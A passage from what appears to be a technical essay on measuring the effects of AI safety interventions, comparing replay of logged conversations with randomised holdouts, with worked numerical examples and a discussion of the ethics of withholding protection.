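3. If replay produces each response as often as the live system would, and each of these responses could also occur in the experiment, averaging r(x, m) over the replayed responses gives the average outcome in context x.
4. If the experiment's contexts are representative of the traffic that the developer cares about, averaging over them gives the result for everyone.

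The log of users' own choices appears nowhere in the proof. Jin and Syrgkanis use it only afterwards, to reduce estimation error.

Scores taken from the log can give the wrong effect, as a numerical example illustrates. Suppose 20% of the people who ask a certain question have risky intent. A detailed answer leads to harm for 30% of these people and 1% of the others, while a general answer leads to harm for 5% and 0%, respectively. Replay shows that the intervention cuts the share of detailed answers from 60% to 20%. In the experiment, detailed answers lead to harm in 6.8% of cases and general ones in 1.0%, so the intervention changes the harm rate by −0.4 × 5.8 = −2.3 percentage points.

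Now suppose that in the log, 90% of risky users and 20% of the others have switched the intervention off. Then a third of the people who received a detailed answer are risky, and the harm rates are 10.7% for detailed answers and 0.7% for general ones. Combining these rates with the same replay gives an estimate of −4.0 points, even though the replay is perfect.

For settings included in the experiment, comparing the randomised groups would give the right answer without replay. Replay can make the estimate more precise, because each scored response provides information about every setting that could have produced it. The same reasoning should extend to a setting outside the experiment if its responses resemble those scored in the experiment, though the theorem does not cover that case.

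Jin and Syrgkanis used two benchmarks to test six ways of combining the data, and simulated both the log and the experiment by sampling from stored outputs. In one benchmark, 20 systems summarised 48 news articles. The researchers used each method's estimates to pick a system for each article, then measured how far that system's score fell short of the best available, on a scale from 0 to 1.

With 2,000 logged outcomes and 20 randomised ones, the experiment-only method lost 0.0170 and the best method that used the log lost 0.0128. With 200 randomised outcomes, the experiment-only method did slightly better, at 0.0121 against 0.0128. It was also slightly better when the log had 20,000 outcomes. Across all 48 combinations of conditions, the best method on average pooled both sources and used the experiment to decide how much weight to give the log. On the other benchmark, which used patches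 for real software faults, the best method depended on how much the score rewarded fixing the fault.

Even the method that used only the confounded log did fairly well on the summaries, but this is weak evidence that it would do well on real logs. The simulated users differed only in how much they valued four qualities of a summary, whereas confounding in Twitter's data reversed the sign of three out of four effects. Jin and Syrgkanis advise confirming any deployment decision with a live randomised trial.

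Step 1 fails for longer conversations, because an exchange that includes the user's later messages depends on U. Exchanges with three rewordings of a refused request come mostly from determined users, so their average outcome doesn't represent everyone who sent the same opening message. Treating each message as a new context doesn't solve this, because the setting influences which later contexts arise. Replay also cannot supply the messages a real user would have written.

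### What a holdout measures

In a randomised holdout, the developer withholds an intervention from a random group of users. Comparing them with the other users over a month captures the effects of retries and changes of habit, which replay leaves out. If users can override the setting, the random assignment can also serve as an instrument.

Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, used random control groups to test filters for offensive content. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two trials, each comparing 50,000 users who had a filter with 50,000 who saw everything. In 2022, the filter hid comments only after someone had reported them, and it cut views of offensive comments by 12%. In a trial that began in late 2023, the filter scored posts as soon as people wrote them and cut views of offensive posts by 95%.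 Neither trial found a significant change in how often people visited or in what they wrote, including offensive content.

An analyst could have predicted the fall in views from the filter's scores, but needed a control group to learn how people behaved later. The result is less conclusive for rare behaviour. In the 2022 trial, users wrote an average of 0.012 offensive comments without the filter and 0.013 with it. The 95% interval for the difference is about −0.003 to +0.005, so the filter could have reduced offensive comments by about a quarter or increased them by about 40%.

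Some companies keep a permanent holdout that never receives any new feature. This measures the combined effect of all the features, so it can't isolate the effect of one safety intervention. It can also weaken other experiments. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) considers features that work only if both people in an interaction have them. If 10% of users are in the permanent holdout, someone in a small new experiment gets the feature in only about 90% of interactions. A separate holdout for each intervention, with a fixed end date, is usually better.

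### Designing the next rollout

*Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (Bakshy, Eckles and Bernstein, 2014) describes PlanOut, Facebook's system for running experiments. Much of its design would suit a safety rollout. PlanOut assigns users with a hash that includes a label unique to each experiment, so assignments in different experiments are independent. When the application requests the assigned settings, PlanOut logs them and the inputs by default.

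The log should also record the probability of each assignment, because developers often change it during a rollout. Suppose the intervention reaches a random 10% of conversations in one week and 90% in the next, and both weeks have the same number of conversations. It cuts the harm rate from 4% to 2% in the first week and from 2% to 1% in the second, so the average effect is −1.5 percentage points. Pooling the two weeks gives harm rates of 3.8% without the intervention and 1.1% with it, so the effect appears to be −2.7 points. Weighting each conversation by the inverse of the recorded probability of its assignment restores the estimate of −1.5.

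The component that produces each response should record its version and settings for every message. PlanOut's record shows that the application requested a setting, but a fallback could still send the request to another model. A developer who also saves the full input for a random sample of conversations can replay them later, with the users' permission.

The router should also score holdout conversations and log what it would have done, without acting on the result. The analyst can then compare only the conversations in which the intervention would have made a difference. Nextdoor did something similar in 2022, when it enrolled people only once they opened a thread with a comment that the filter could hide. In a chat service, this comparison should start from each user's first such conversation, because the intervention may influence later ones.

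Developers can estimate the separate effects of changes released together by randomising each one. In 2012 Facebook showed a banner encouraging people to vote to 97% of American users of voting age. It made 98% of those with the banner and half of those without it eligible to see stories about friends who had voted. About 95% of users therefore had both features, while three groups of 1.5% to 2% lacked one or both. A developer could release a filter and a new system prompt in the same way, with most users protected by both.

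Bakshy and colleagues also describe a "backtest", a small experiment after launch that gives some users the old version to check whether the decision to launch was right. For a safety measure, a holdout is easier to justify during the launch than afterwards, because the developer then knows less about whether the measure works. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), an experiment on 1% of the users of a platform called TipTop, reports a useful precaution. The researcher chose the control users at the start to keep other tests from affecting their outcomes.

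Before launch, the developer should choose the proxies, assign their roles, save their values and fix the grader. Otherwise an analyst could try many pairs of proxies and keep the one that gives the result they want. Williams and colleagues registered their hypotheses and scoring rules before GPT-5.4's release, then revised their predictions after the release but before seeing the outcomes. They later found that they had copied one earlier rate as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, an error that had favoured replay. Because they had registered the test, readers can see how the correction changed the result.

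A holdout would also provide the missing test of proxy estimates against a randomised result. If the two agreed in several rollouts, there would be some reason to trust the same proxies in rollouts where a holdout is unacceptable.

### The cost of withholding protection

For a rare harm, and a holdout much smaller than the rest of the service, the earlier sample-size formula simplifies to about

n = 7.85 × p₀ / (p₀ − p₁)²

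conversations in the holdout, where p₀ and p₁ are the harm rates without and with the intervention. Multiplying n by p₀ − p₁ gives the number of harmful outputs that the intervention would have prevented there:

7.85 / (relative reduction in harm).

If the intervention halves harm, a holdout large enough to detect the effect would lead to an expected 16 or so extra harmful outputs, however rare the harm is. In the chat service, the holdout would need about 1,100 conversations. If harm occurred in only 10 of every 100,000 conversations, it would need about 314,000. Detecting a 10% reduction would lead to about 79 extra harmful outputs. If each user has 20 conversations with the same intent throughout, these figures roughly double.

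A wrong decision can cause much more harm than a holdout. In the chat service, the plain comparison suggested that the intervention increased harm by 0.29 points. Switching it off for that reason would add about 820 harmful outputs per 100,000 conversations. A holdout is clearly worthwhile if the harm is crude language, but most developers would rightly refuse to run one that led to 16 cases of practical help with suicide.

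Withholding protection may also affect people outside the experiment. *Reducing Sexual Predation and Victimization Through Warnings and Awareness among High-Risk Users* (2025) reports a trial on an online platform from February to June 2022, in which high-risk players in the control group received no warnings. If the warnings worked, some of the harm from withholding them fell on other players. *Outer Limits* (2026) points out that experiments on live platforms can affect people who did not consent to take part. TipTop's users had agreed to experiments in the terms and conditions, but such an agreement is a weak justification for withholding protection from a serious danger, and it doesn't cover third parties.

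But safety interventions can also have bad effects, so withholding one is not always harmful. Hu and colleagues tested a system that rewrites blocked responses instead of refusing. Reviewers found that some rewritten answers on topics close to self-harm left out crisis-line information that was in the original.

Randomising the order of release is often the best compromise. If engineers need two weeks to extend a filter to all users anyway, choosing the order at random keeps nobody waiting beyond those two weeks. Users who are still waiting form the comparison group. This measures only effects that appear within two weeks, and it may delay protection for the users at greatest risk if the developer would otherwise have protected them first. The developer could give those users the filter immediately and randomise the rest, but the result would then apply only to the rest.

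Comparing the new measure with the existing one would also leave nobody unprotected, but it would not show how much harm either prevents. For the gravest harms, a developer can give everyone the intervention at once and use replay to measure its effect on the next response, with safeguards to keep the regenerated text from anyone who could misuse it. Replay would leave the effect on what users do afterwards uncertain.
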